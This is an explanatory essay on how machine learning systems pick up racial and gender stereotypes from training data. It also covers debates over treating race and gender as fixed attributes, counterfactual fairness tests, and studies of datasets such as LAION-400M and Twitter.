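# Racial and Gender Stereotypes in Machine Learning: Evidence, Causes and Alternatives

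## What stereotypes and essentialism are, and how a model learns from human data

Machine learning systems get their picture of people from material that people made: web pages, captioned photographs, labels typed in by hired workers. That material carries stereotypes about race and gender, and systems that learn from it reproduce many of them. Describing the problem precisely takes some vocabulary from psychology, and these four sentences bring out most of it:

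- Many nurses are women.
- This nurse is probably a woman.
- Women are nurturing.
- Women are nurturing by nature.

"Many nurses are women" is a true statistic. Women made up 87.3% of the 3.5 million registered nurses in the United States in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. "This nurse is probably a woman" applies the statistic to one person. "Women are nurturing" is a *generic*, a sentence that describes a kind without stating a quantity. Adding "by nature" makes the claim essentialist, because it attributes the trait to a cause inherent in women.

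A *stereotype* is a belief or learned association that ties a trait to a social group and is used to judge individual members. It need not be false or hostile, so the mild guess about the nurse counts. The philosopher Erin Beeghly defends a similarly broad account, on which stereotyping someone means to "judge that person by group membership", as Puddifoot (2026) explains in *Book Review*. Other researchers include harm in the definition. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) test AI systems that take speech as input, and they reserve "stereotypical bias" for harmful cases where a system draws unwarranted inferences about individuals. They don't count cases where a system adapts an answer to the speaker's gender at the user's request. The broad definition is the better starting point because it leaves open whether a stereotype is accurate or harmful.

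### Essentialism and its rival

*Essentialism* is the belief that members of a category share a fixed inner nature that causes their visible traits. In *Childhood Essentialism*, the developmental psychologist Susan Gelman treats it as a bias in how people think, which doesn't imply that essences exist. She also calls it a placeholder, because people assume that something inside makes a girl a girl without knowing much about what it is.

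Psychologists test for essentialist beliefs indirectly, because nobody can point to the essence itself. In one task, they tell a child about a newborn rabbit that grows up among monkeys and never sees another rabbit, then ask whether it will want carrots or a banana. The essentialist answer is carrots. In a version about people, they ask whether a girl who grows up with only men around her will want dresses and dolls, and children aged 3 to 11 tend to predict that she will.

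In *Essentialist beliefs about social categories*, Haslam, Rothschild and Ernst (2000) collected ratings of forty social categories on nine elements of essentialism and found two independent dimensions. One was how far people saw a category as a natural kind, found in nature and fixed. The other was how far they saw its members as a coherent, uniform group with a common core. Because the dimensions are independent, a category rated high on naturalness is not necessarily rated high on uniformity.

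Researchers do not agree that essentialism has two components, and the lists Gelman collects range from four to eleven. People can also accept one component without another, sometimes unexpectedly. For example, six-to-eight-year-olds who learn that a characteristic is inborn do not conclude that it cannot change. A single question is therefore a poor test of essentialism as a whole.

A *structural explanation* attributes a group difference to circumstances, rules or treatment rather than to the members' nature. Northwestern University's *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* (2026) describes a comparison of nations in which researchers concluded that beliefs about the sexes follow the roles women and men hold. As women's share of degrees rose, people came to see the sexes as equally competent. Yet where more women headed government agencies, people still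 ascribed more communion (roughly, warmth and concern for others) to women than to men, probably because women tend to run agencies that deal with matters such as family and children. On this account, people see women doing nurturing jobs and mistakenly conclude that women are nurturing by nature.

A comparison across nations leaves some doubt about whether roles shape stereotypes or the reverse, since stereotypes also steer people into roles. Gelman describes a loop of this kind, in which people who believe that two groups differ deeply adopt customs of dress, speech and separation that make the groups differ more, which then seems to confirm the belief. Neither explanation requires the groups to have an inner nature that makes them different.

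### Accurate stereotypes

Some stereotypes closely match measured differences between groups. *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes Alice Eagly and Judith Hall's review of 57 studies of beliefs about gender differences. People got the direction right in 85% of 673 comparisons. They were less accurate about the size of the differences, underestimating them in occupations and cognitive abilities and overestimating them in personality and social attitudes. Pooled beliefs correlated with the real differences at 0.77 on average, and individual people's beliefs at 0.54. *Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals* makes the stronger claim that stereotype accuracy is among the largest and most replicable findings in social psychology.

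The psychologists Lin Bian and Andrei Cimpian object that such studies ask for numerical estimates, while people mostly reason about groups with generics, general statements whose acceptance depends little on numbers. People accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes do, and they reject "books are paperbacks" although most books are. However, people who hear an unfamiliar generic tend to assume that nearly every member of the group has the trait. In one set of experiments, most participants estimated that more than 90% did. A speaker can therefore base a generic on a weak pattern, and a listener can take it to apply to almost the whole group.

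*Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, a reply on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, points out that beliefs about animals give no direct information about the accuracy of beliefs about people. That is a fair objection to the mosquito example, but *How generic language shapes the development of social thought* (Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie, 2025) gives an example about people. People will accept "Democrats support affirmative action" after learning that 25% of Democrats do, provided that only 5% of Republicans do. The two sides are partly measuring different things, since people's numerical estimates can be accurate, but a claim like "women are nurturing" contains no number to check.

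Even a perfect estimate doesn't identify the cause of what it measures. The 87.3% figure is equally consistent with explanations based on women's nature, pay, school advice or how men are treated on hospital wards.

An accurate statistic about a group doesn't justify every judgement of an individual. About 3.1 million women and roughly 450,000 men work as registered nurses in the United States, so a nurse is very probably a woman. But 76.9 million women are employed, so an employed woman has only about a 4% chance of being a nurse. A system that assumes a woman is a nurse because most nurses are women is therefore making a bad error. Even the guess that a nurse is a woman is wrong for the men in the job, and it is useless once a nurse has mentioned being a man. *Introduction to the book symposium* (Trakas, 2025) reports Puddifoot's earlier argument that whether applying a stereotype makes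 a judgement more accurate depends on many factors, not only on whether the stereotype is true and how ambiguous the evidence is.

### How a language model learns

A *language model* is a system that learns to predict text. To train one, a program first splits a very large collection of text into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model takes in a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, normally −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. It adjusts the model's parameters, billions of internal numbers, slightly to reduce the penalty. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers usually then tune the model to follow instructions and to give answers people prefer.

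Suppose the collection contains a hundred sentences beginning "The nurse said that", of which 90 continue with "she" and 10 with "he". If the model assigns probability p to "she" and 1 − p to "he", its average penalty is −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.9. A well-trained model therefore matches the frequencies in its text. It has no separate step for checking whether the text is true or determining why nurses are so often "she".

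Training text can misrepresent the world because writers mention what strikes them as unusual, so "male nurse" is a more common phrase than "female nurse". The model can add a second distortion when it generates text. If the training text uses "she" 90 times out of 100 in some context, a system that always picks the most likely word will write "she" all 100 times. This is *amplification* relative to the training data, and it can happen even if the model learned the frequencies correctly.

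The model turns each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a word, sentence or image so that similar items lie close together. Training sets these numbers through the same adjustments that improve prediction. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings because they call for similar predictions. Researchers often measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two lists a and b, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If "nurse" often appears near "she" and "her" in the text, its embedding will tend to lie nearer to "woman" than to "man", but the distance doesn't show why the words appear together.

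Essentialist ideas can arrive the same way without anyone stating them. Gelman notes that parents rarely state these ideas when they talk to young children, but convey them through labels and generics. Experiments show that generics spread essentialist belief. If adult writing works similarly, deleting every openly essentialist sentence from a training collection would leave most of the message in place.

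### Images and preferences

An image classifier learns from labeled pictures. It predicts each picture's label, and training adjusts it when the prediction is wrong. Many image generators learn from captioned pictures. The training program adds random noise to a picture, the model uses the caption to help predict that noise, and training adjusts the model when the prediction is off. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

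A prompt such as "a nurse" does not specify sex, age or skin colour, but a picture has to show a particular nurse. The image generator fills in these details based on what accompanied the word in its training data. Many generators also push each picture to match the prompt more closely, which makes the pictures somewhat less varied.

A language model trained only to predict text merely continues what it is given, so developers next train it on examples of instructions with good answers. They then apply *preference tuning*, which rewards the model for answers that human or automated raters prefer. In a common version, raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns to give each answer a score r such that the probability of raters preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

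In preference tuning, raters see only one or two answers at a time. They can mark down an answer that claims women are nurturing by nature, but they can't tell when the nurse is a woman in every one of a thousand stories, because each story looks fine on its own. Preference tuning should therefore change a model's statements about groups more than its habits of portraying them.

Those habits also carry over into systems built on the model. Ambilduke and colleagues tested eight speech systems built on language models and found stereotyped behaviour towards female and elderly speakers. The behaviour persisted when they replaced the recordings with transcripts, which suggests that much of it came from the language model rather than from voice processing.

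### Essentialist behaviour without beliefs

Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether language models believe anything. Most of the evidence on stereotypes does not depend on the answer. Even for human beings, Puddifoot's definition of a stereotype does not insist on belief, Trakas notes, since stereotypes can exist as implicit attitudes. A model that gives "she" a probability of 0.9 needs no theory of what women are. Its output may still be just what a convinced essentialist would have written, with the same effect on a reader or a job applicant. The useful question is what to look for in the output, and three signs recur in the research:

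1. Traits predicted from group alone. The model's guess about a person's job, skill or character shifts when only the race or gender changes.
2. Members portrayed as alike. Stories or pictures of one group vary less than those of another, or less than the real people do.
3. Differences explained by inner nature. Asked why two groups differ, or why a person failed, the model cites what they are and leaves out their circumstances.

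A model that predicts people's traits from their group alone is stereotyping, even if nothing in its output is essentialist. Haslam and colleagues found that people's beliefs about social groups vary along two dimensions. One is how much they see a group as a coherent whole with a common core, and the other is how much they see it as a natural kind, with natural and fixed differences from other groups. Portraying a group's members as alike corresponds to the first dimension. Explaining group differences by inner nature draws on both, because it combines belief in a common core with belief that the differences are natural and fixed. The two dimensions were independent in people's ratings, so near-identical stories about a group are only weak evidence that a model will also present the group's traits as natural and fixed.

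*Talent or Luck?* (2025) examines whether models attribute success and failure to internal causes, such as effort and ability, or external ones, such as luck and task difficulty. In scenarios with a single actor, these attributions differed most between male and female subjects. Effort is internal but can change, so only a tendency to attribute outcomes to ability comes close to essentialism.

A model's stated views are distinct from its behaviour. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compares models' answers to sexism and racism questionnaires designed for people with the reference letters the models write and the neighbourhoods they recommend to users whose profiles differ only in race.

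Other methods support different kinds of conclusions. Conceptual argument can show that a label rests on a bad assumption, but not how often that assumption causes harm. Inspecting a dataset shows what a model could have learned from it. Association tests can detect links the model has learned, which may not affect its decisions. Experiments that change only the identity cue give the best evidence of cause, but only for the prompts and models tested. To show that a model exaggerates, researchers have to compare the people it generates with real people, using a sound base rate (how common the trait is). A failure in a public product proves that the problem occurs in use but gives little evidence of how often. Trials of remedies can establish that a measured bias shrank, and in careful trials researchers also check what else changed.

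## Arguments about treating race and gender as fixed attributes

To test whether a system treats women or Black people worse than others, someone first has to record who is a woman and who is Black. This usually means adding a column to a table that has one row per person, which commits the designer to three assumptions about race and gender. Each person has exactly one value. The value describes the person alone, as height does, so it should be the same whoever records it. And the value isn't expected to change, since the cell has no date.

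The best-known dispute in the field is about COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. This finding relied on race labels from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. One of the ProPublica journalists did not know how the office had assigned them, according to *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020). Police forces may ask people their race, copy it from state records or judge by looking, and one person's recorded race can differ between files in the same jurisdiction.

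People can build a table like this without holding essentialist beliefs. But a program that reads it receives race as a property of the person, with no information about who made the judgement or why.

### The paradox of racial categories

Benthall and Haynes (2019) argue in *Racial categories in machine learning* that American racial categories began as a way of ranking people. The first US census, in 1790, counted free white people separately from "all other free persons" and slaves, and a law of the same year opened naturalisation only to free white people. The boundaries between categories then changed with politics. The census added "mulatto" and "quadroon", later dropped both, and by 1930 classified anyone with any African ancestry as Negro. In 1922 the Supreme Court refused citizenship to Takao Ozawa because he was not Caucasian, but a year later it refused Bhagat Singh Thind because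 he was not white, even though he counted as Caucasian.

Benthall and Haynes describe a cycle that sustains racial categories. People assign each other a race, and segregation then sorts them by race into different neighbourhoods, schools and jobs. Those places offer unequal chances, and the unequal results make the categories look like natural divisions, so people keep assigning them.

This leaves the designer of a machine learning system with a dilemma. If the system ignores race, it still learns from unequal outcomes and reproduces them through features that correlate with race, such as an address. COMPAS, for example, did not take race as an input. If the system uses race, the designer has to place every person in a classification that was built to rank people. "There is nothing fair about racial categories," they write, and using them helps to preserve them even when the purpose is fairness.

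The evidence for the first half of the argument is much better than for the second. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes a health program, applied to roughly 200 million Americans a year, that chose patients for extra care by predicting what they would cost. Black patients face more barriers to care and so tend to cost less, and the program treated them as healthier than they were. They made up 17.7% of the patients it selected, a share that would have been 46.5% without the bias. The second half concerns how record-keeping affects people's beliefs, and Benthall and Haynes support it mainly with history. An experiment could test it by giving one group racial statistics to work with and another group the same facts without the racial breakdown, then checking whether the first group comes to see race as more natural.

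An obvious objection is that nobody could have found the gaps in the health program or COMPAS without race labels. Benthall and Haynes don't recommend ignoring race, and they want every racial label stored with a note of who assigned it, when and in what circumstances. As an alternative to using the labels, they propose that an algorithm search data on appearance, class and ancestry for groups that live apart or rarely mix. The designer would then apply fairness corrections to those groups without naming a race.

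Hanna and colleagues accept the diagnosis but think it would be a grave error to replace race with these race-like groups. People keep sorting each other by race whatever the algorithm finds. Groups derived from housing patterns may not be suitable for studying courts or schools. Users would also probably read the new groups as races, as customers of genetic testing companies do with their ancestry results. The first point seems decisive for detecting discrimination, because a landlord who turns away Black applicants is using the ordinary racial category, so an investigator has to use it too.

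### Race as several measurements

Hanna and colleagues would keep measuring race but stop treating it as a single variable. They borrow a scheme from the sociologist Wendy Roth that separates several things the word "race" covers.

| Dimension | Typical measurement | Suited to studying |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | An open question about how people describe themselves | Voting, social networks |
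| Self-classification | A box ticked on a form | Population change, rates of illness |
| Observed race | An interviewer's judgement | Discrimination, segregation |
| Reflected race | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair, facial features | Discrimination, gaps in income and health care |

A person's self-reported race can differ from the race others perceive. A woman may tick "Black" on a form while shop guards take her for Hispanic. A study of racial profiling that relies on the form will put her in the wrong group, because profiling depends on how others see her. Hanna and colleagues cite a comparison of five ways of recording race, in which the findings about inequality in the United States differed with each method.

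Their other claim is that race is relational, meaning that it lies in how institutions and people treat one another and not inside individuals. They think common definitions of fairness leave this out. Demographic parity, for example, requires P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1), where Ŷ is the system's decision and A is the group. The equation stays the same if the two groups are swapped, so it doesn't reflect that white Americans enslaved Black Americans and not the reverse.

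A defender of parity can answer that a measurement is useful even if it doesn't record causes, just as a thermometer is useful without showing why a patient has a fever. This is reasonable when researchers use parity figures as a description, which Hanna and colleagues also allow, but it doesn't justify a company's use of equal rates as proof that its system is just.

Some of this argument can be tested. One line of research found that Americans' racial classification, by themselves and by others, changed after events such as receiving welfare or going to prison. Benthall and Haynes note that critics attribute these changes to measurement error. Repeated interviews, with several independent raters each time, could distinguish real changes from measurement error. Surveys could not settle whether "race" ought to mean how people identify themselves or how others classify them.

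### Gender read from a face

Automatic gender recognition software guesses a person's gender from a photograph or video. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) reviewed 58 papers from thirty years of facial recognition research to see how researchers who build and use this software understand gender. The researchers treated gender as binary more than 90% of the time and as unchangeable more than 70% of the time, according to Privacy International's *Facial recognition research erases trans and nonbinary people*. In research specifically about gender, they treated it as purely physiological more than 80% of the time.

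Together these assumptions come close to essentialism, the idea that people have a fixed nature in the body that shows on the surface. Keyes argues that they leave no room for transgender people. On this view, the designers' definition of gender rules out the correct answer for a trans woman in advance, so when the software labels her "male", it is not an ordinary error.

*Fairness through Feedback* (2025) finds that most gender recognition tools still return only "male" or "female". It distinguishes sex (chromosomes, hormones, reproductive organs), gender, and gender expression, such as a masculine or feminine appearance. A camera captures gender expression and some bodily features, so these tools can only infer gender from those.

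More accurate gender classifiers would not remove the problem because, as Gebru points out in *Race and Gender*, the task itself assumes that gender looks much the same across times and cultures. She and Joy Buolamwini had earlier audited commercial gender classifiers and found error rates of up to 35.5% for darker-skinned women, against at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. They sorted the faces by skin type because they considered race too unstable a category. Hanna and colleagues remark in a footnote that the audit still used two gender categories, which illustrates how hard it is to audit a category without using it.

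Most people are cisgender (their gender matches the sex recorded at birth), so software that guesses between two genders will usually be right. This supports binary classification, but overall accuracy doesn't show whom the errors affect. If 1% of a population is transgender and the software misgenders every one of them, it can still be 99% accurate. Keyes's counts describe what researchers assumed, and only a study of systems in use could show how often those assumptions hurt anyone.

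### The objection to flipping an attribute

A popular test of fairness is to change the person's race or gender in a case and check whether the decision changes. American courts have reasoned the same way. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, the court asked whether an employer would have treated a worker the same if only the worker's race had been different. Phenomenal World (2019) notes that Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, cites the ruling to support his own account of discrimination.

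Kusner and colleagues gave the idea a formal version in 2017 under the name counterfactual fairness. For a person with features x in group a, it requires

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a),

where Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the person would have received as a member of group a′. Calculating it takes a causal model, because changing the group also changes everything the group causes. The simpler and more common test edits the name or label and leaves the rest of the input alone. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) turns the idea into a training objective for language models, rewarding similar behaviour when only the demographic details of a prompt differ.

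In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that both versions rest on a mistake about what sex is. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared when researchers compared men and women within each department, because women had applied more often to departments with many applicants per place. Pearl draws this as a diagram in which sex affects the choice of department, and both affect admission. To isolate the direct effect of sex, one imagines everyone applying to the same department and then switches the applicants' sex.

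Their argument against this procedure runs as follows.

1. Switching sex while holding the department fixed assumes *modularity*, the principle that one part of a causal system can change while the others go on working as before. Sex has to be one thing and choice of department another, and each must keep its meaning when the other changes.
2. Modularity suits causes. A thrown rock breaks a window, and the rock and the window exist independently. It doesn't suit *constitutive* relations, in which the parts make up the thing. Hydrogen and oxygen atoms compose a water molecule, and taking away a hydrogen atom leaves something other than water.
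3. Social categories have constitutive parts. Suppose that papal authority and Sunday Mass help to make Catholicism what it is. Then one can't measure the effect of being Catholic apart from them, and if every Catholic switched to Saturday services at a temple, "Catholic" would mean something else. One Catholic can skip Mass without changing the category, but she skips it as a Catholic.
4. Sex as a social status resembles Catholicism in this respect. Mathematics is "a male-y thing", in their phrase, because more men apply to study it and because people associate it with men. Such patterns are part of what it is to be a man or a woman in this society.
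5. So no input exists in which sex differs and everything else is equal. Holding the mathematics department fixed while switching sex alters what the department signifies about the applicant.

They support the fourth step with a thought experiment about attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but the rejection lacks the special wrong of sex discrimination because earlobes have no social meaning. Sex discrimination is wrong in this special way because sex organises careers and expectations everywhere. If so, a test that removes those social effects to isolate "sex on its own" also removes what made the treatment discriminatory.

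The earlobe case doesn't quite prove the fourth step. In a society that kept left-handed people out of the professions, turning away a left-handed applicant would be wrong in the same special way, yet left-handedness would still be a fact about hands. Social meaning can explain why a kind of treatment is wrong without being part of the trait. We can still conclude, more cautiously, that nobody can interpret a flip test without knowing the social facts around the trait.

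### One job application

Suppose Claire Morgan applies for a job as a senior programmer. Her résumé lists a mathematics degree, a scholarship for women in computing, six years of experience and a two-year break to look after a child. The employer uses a model to score applicants, and an auditor wants to know whether the model discriminates against women. The auditor changes "Claire" to "Daniel" and runs the résumé through the model again.

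The first difficulty is the scholarship, which Daniel could not have won because it was only for women. Deleting it takes an honour away from him, and replacing it with a general scholarship gives him one that he would have won against a larger field. The line about childcare can stay word for word, but such a break is rarer for a father than for a mother, and a reader may find Daniel admirably devoted or suspect that he lost a job. The mathematics degree also carries different information, since fewer women than men study the subject.

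The auditor could instead give Daniel the résumé that a man with his abilities would probably have, with eight years of experience and no break. The comparison would then include the effects of sex on careers, but the two résumés would differ in much more than sex.

A hiring model can pass a test that changes only the applicant's name and still give women lower scores than men on average. Suppose a model gives 70 points to applicants without a career break and 60 to those with one, whatever their name. Changing a man's name to a woman's doesn't affect the score, so the model passes. But if 40% of the women who apply and 5% of the men have taken a break, women average 66 points and men 69.5. Whether that gap is discrimination depends on whether an employer may fairly count breaks against applicants, which running the model again can't determine.

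### What a changed name still measures

A modest defence of the flip test largely avoids the objection. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) examines only whether a scoring system's own use of proxies for a protected trait changed a particular decision. This requires only the ability to query the system, not a theory of what a woman is or a causal model of society. If the system rejects Claire but accepts Daniel on the same résumé, the name changed the decision, and Claire has good reason to complain.

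Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that anyone can alter one person's file and watch what a decision-maker does, but they dispute what the result means. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) observes that a name rarely signals a single attribute. A reaction to "Lakisha" may therefore be partly a reaction to class. In a segregated city, changing an applicant's race but not their postal code can also produce a combination that almost never occurs, a problem that *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) raises for audits of lending. For these reasons, passing a flip test is only weak evidence in a system's favour, though failing one is strong evidence against it.

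Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, rejects the premise, which both sides tend to share, that a causal effect must hold all else equal. He reanalyses an experiment in which Hispanic adults rated a politician introduced either as Josh Martin, who is white, or as Josué Martínez, who is Latino. Some heard a speech that included two sentences in Spanish, spoken with an American or a native accent. On a scale from 0 to 1, Martin and Martínez both scored 0.49 with the American accent. With the native accent, Martin scored 0.63 and Martínez 0.62. When accent was held equal, the effect of being Hispanic was −0.01, indistinguishable from zero.

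But accents differ between real Anglo and Hispanic candidates. Among people who ran for the US House and advertised in Spanish, 96% of the Anglos had an American accent and 83% of the Hispanics had a native one. When Leavitt weighted the scores by those shares, the Hispanic candidate scored 0.10 higher. This figure and the one for equal accents are both causal effects from the same randomised experiment. They differ because the weighted figure counts a typical way of speaking as part of being Hispanic.

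This is a good answer to the claim that experiments cannot capture a category as society constructs it. It is also consistent with much of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument, because someone must decide what belongs to the category before anyone can interpret the number. Data can still inform that decision. People evidently perceive ethnicity partly through speech, for example. When Martin spoke English, 8% of respondents took him for Hispanic despite the label, and 35% did when he spoke Spanish with a native accent.

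Other researchers try to avoid switching a person's race or gender. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) uses "backtracking" counterfactuals, which keep the causal laws intact, to work out what earlier conditions would have had to differ. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) describes a proposal to study things that people can change, such as income or schooling. Researchers who keep the formal definition of counterfactual fairness often can't calculate it exactly. Rho (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, shows that the available data may not determine a single answer, and estimates a range instead.

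### Real differences and useful predictions

Some critics of fairness research make the opposite objection. They argue that groups differ on average and that people's beliefs about the differences are often roughly right, as Eagly and Hall's review found for gender. In their view, a system that discards this information will make worse predictions, which can hurt people in every group.

Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of another have a disease. A perfect test would flag those same percentages, but it would violate demographic parity, which requires flagging both groups at the same rate. Carey and Wu list this among the drawbacks of parity, because it ignores any real correlation between group and outcome. American constitutional law also permits some distinctions based on such correlations. The Virginia Military Institute may not treat sex as a sign of the "will and capacity" to succeed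 there, but it may set different training requirements for women and men. *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms* remarks that it is surprisingly unclear why the law allows some of these distinctions and not others.

One reply is that the data may record the wrong thing. The health program predicted costs, which were a bad measure of illness. Gebru gives a similar example from Oakland, where a national survey showed drug use spread fairly evenly across the city, while police reports of it were concentrated in mostly Black neighbourhoods. The supposed group difference is largely an error in the police data. Software trained on that data sends more officers to those neighbourhoods, they make more arrests, and the arrests become new training data.

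Gebru gives the example of a hiring model trained on careers at a company hostile to women. The model may correctly predict that women will do badly there, and screening them out then helps keep the company hostile. Even if the prediction is correct, it reflects the company at least as much as the women. Gebru also cites the history of programming, which went from a women's job to a men's job within about twenty years. Human nature doesn't change that fast, so a structural explanation fits better.

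Group differences may still be useful for prediction, even if these arguments are correct. A researcher can test this by training a model with and without a column for race or gender and comparing its errors on people it wasn't trained on, provided that the recorded outcome is the one that matters. The column will often add little accuracy once the model has direct evidence about the individual, but in parts of medicine it will add a lot. Whether a person should lose a job because of an accurate generalisation is a moral question that can't be settled by comparing error rates.

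### Biological accounts of sex and ancestry

Several philosophers reject the view that these categories are entirely social. Alex Byrne argues that a woman is an adult human female, with "female" understood biologically. Robin Andreasen has defended the view that races are branches of the human family tree, populations that bred mostly among themselves. Quayshawn Spencer argues that the racial groups in official American statistics correspond to five clusters that geneticists find in human DNA. These views have some solid support, since descent is real and geneticists can often tell from a genome which continent a person's ancestors came from.

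Gebru takes the opposite view, that race has no biological basis. Hanna and colleagues make a narrower claim, reporting wide agreement that racial categories don't describe genetically distinct populations. They urge researchers to distinguish ancestry from race. Researchers can use genetic data to measure how closely genetic clusters match census categories and how much people vary within each category. But much of the philosophical dispute is about whether "race" is the right name for the clusters, which these measurements can't settle.

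The outcome of this debate matters less for machine learning than it may seem. A system that processes résumés or photographs has no data on anyone's chromosomes or ancestors. The Broward County labels recorded how an office classified people, and a face classifier relies on features like hair and jawlines. So even if Byrne and Spencer are right about sex and race, the race and gender columns in these datasets record something else. Neither account implies that the members of a group share a temperament or a talent. When biology matters, a designer can often record the relevant fact directly. For example, a clinic planning prostate checks can ask who has a prostate.

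## What inspection of training data and labels shows

Researchers who inspect training data count the words that appear near "woman", check how faces are labeled, and look at the documents that filters removed. Companies keep the training data of many commercial models private, so most of this work uses public collections. The two best known are C4, which contains about 365 million web documents, and LAION-400M, which contains about 400 million captioned images from the web. Some of this material is openly hateful, but most of the mechanisms that distort how a model represents people would operate even if none of it were written by hateful people.

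### Writers leave out the ordinary

News text mentions plane crashes far more often than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may well be more common, and few people write that grass is green. Researchers call this *reporting bias*. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) takes the crash example from a 2013 study by Gordon and Van Durme. The bias arises because people leave out what their audience already knows. As a result, text describes few likely events and many unlikely ones, as *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains. Impossible events hardly appear at all, so models recognise them easily, but they have more trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones.

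Reporting bias explains the many mentions of male nurses, and it could also make a group look dangerous. Newspapers report robberies but not everyday shopping. If reporters mention ethnicity mainly when the robber belongs to a minority, a model's training data will contain many accounts of robberies by members of that minority and very few of their everyday activities.

Measuring reporting bias requires a standard that doesn't come from text. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) describes one, built by asking people what colours objects usually are. On most measures, the colours mentioned in text matched people's answers better for objects that come in several colours than for objects with one typical colour. Reporting bias would produce this pattern, because people have little reason to mention a colour that readers already know, such as the yellow of a banana.

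Models don't always inherit the distortion. Small language models such as GPT-2 exaggerate it, but Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that the much larger GPT-3 and PaLM came significantly closer to human judgements of typical colour. That is encouraging, but larger models may not correct skewed accounts of people as easily, because writers may have motives for misdescribing people that they don't have for misdescribing the colour of objects.

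### Groups in narrow settings

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to search the whole picture collection for people. They found almost 200 million who were large enough in the frame to judge, and used classifiers to guess each person's gender and race from appearance. They then selected every picture whose caption contained any of 63 crime-related words, and compared each group's share of those pictures with its share of the whole collection.

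Men's share was 57% higher among the crime captions. The share of people who looked Black was 51% higher, and the share who looked Middle Eastern was 206% higher, or roughly triple. The shares of White and East Asian people were each 22% lower.

Girrbach and colleagues also looked for the topics most distinctive of each group, using pointwise mutual information, log [P(i, t) / (P(i) P(t))], where i is a group and t a topic. It is above zero when the two occur together more often than they would by chance. Black men's distinctive topics included basketball, football and assault or injury, and Middle Eastern men's included Islam, firearms and the military. Southeast Asian women's included markets, fruit and vegetables, and white people's included ageing, pregnancy and flowers. People of every race age, and the researchers take the association of ageing with white people as a sign that white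 people are the default human being in the collection.

A person pictured with a crime word in the caption may be a police officer, a victim or an actor rather than a criminal. The race labels are also shaky. The classifier marked more than half of the people "unclear", and two human annotators agreed with each other hardly more than they agreed with the classifier (a kappa of 0.654 against 0.638, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The classifier learned race from pictures whose captions mentioned particular countries and related terms, so it may partly recognise clothes and surroundings. If it labels a man Middle Eastern because he wears a headscarf, the labelling itself partly creates the measured link between Middle Eastern men and Islam. The crime figures for men are more reliable, since the annotators and the classifier never confused men with women.

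### Generics on social media

Philosophers and psychologists often describe generics, such as "women are nurturing", as ubiquitous. Peters and Ojea Quintana (2024), in *Are Generics and Negativity about Social Groups Common on Social Media?*, tested this claim on Twitter. They collected English tweets from 2022 that contained words for political, ethnic or gender groups, and analysed 1.07 million of them. They trained a classifier on 8,000 labelled examples to find the generics, including fragments such as "Asian people: Smart as hell".

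Only 22.4% of the tweets contained a generic, although the researchers had predicted that most would. The share was 29.8% for tweets about ethnic groups, 21.2% for political groups and 18.2% for gender groups. Of the tweets with generics about ethnic groups, 73% were negative in tone, compared with 50% of those about gender groups. Tweets with generics also got more likes and retweets, but the difference was tiny and was statistically significant only because the sample was so large.

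The classifier matched the human labels about 90% of the time, so the true share could be several points higher or lower. Peters and Ojea Quintana also dropped tweets that mentioned more than one kind of group, which probably removed most tweets about Black women, for example. Still, the study is good evidence against the claim that people talk about groups mostly in generics, at least on Twitter. It is also evidence that a model's training data would contain a great many generics if it included such text, since this sample alone had about 240,000 tweets with one. Counting generics can't show whether a model generalises from them as people do.

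### African American English in training text

African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. For example, "He be driving" means that he drives habitually, and "he at home" leaves out a verb that mainstream English requires. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to look for AAE in twelve public text collections. AAE documents made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of nearly every collection. In a baseline collection of educational web pages, the figure was 0.0009%, or nine documents in a million.

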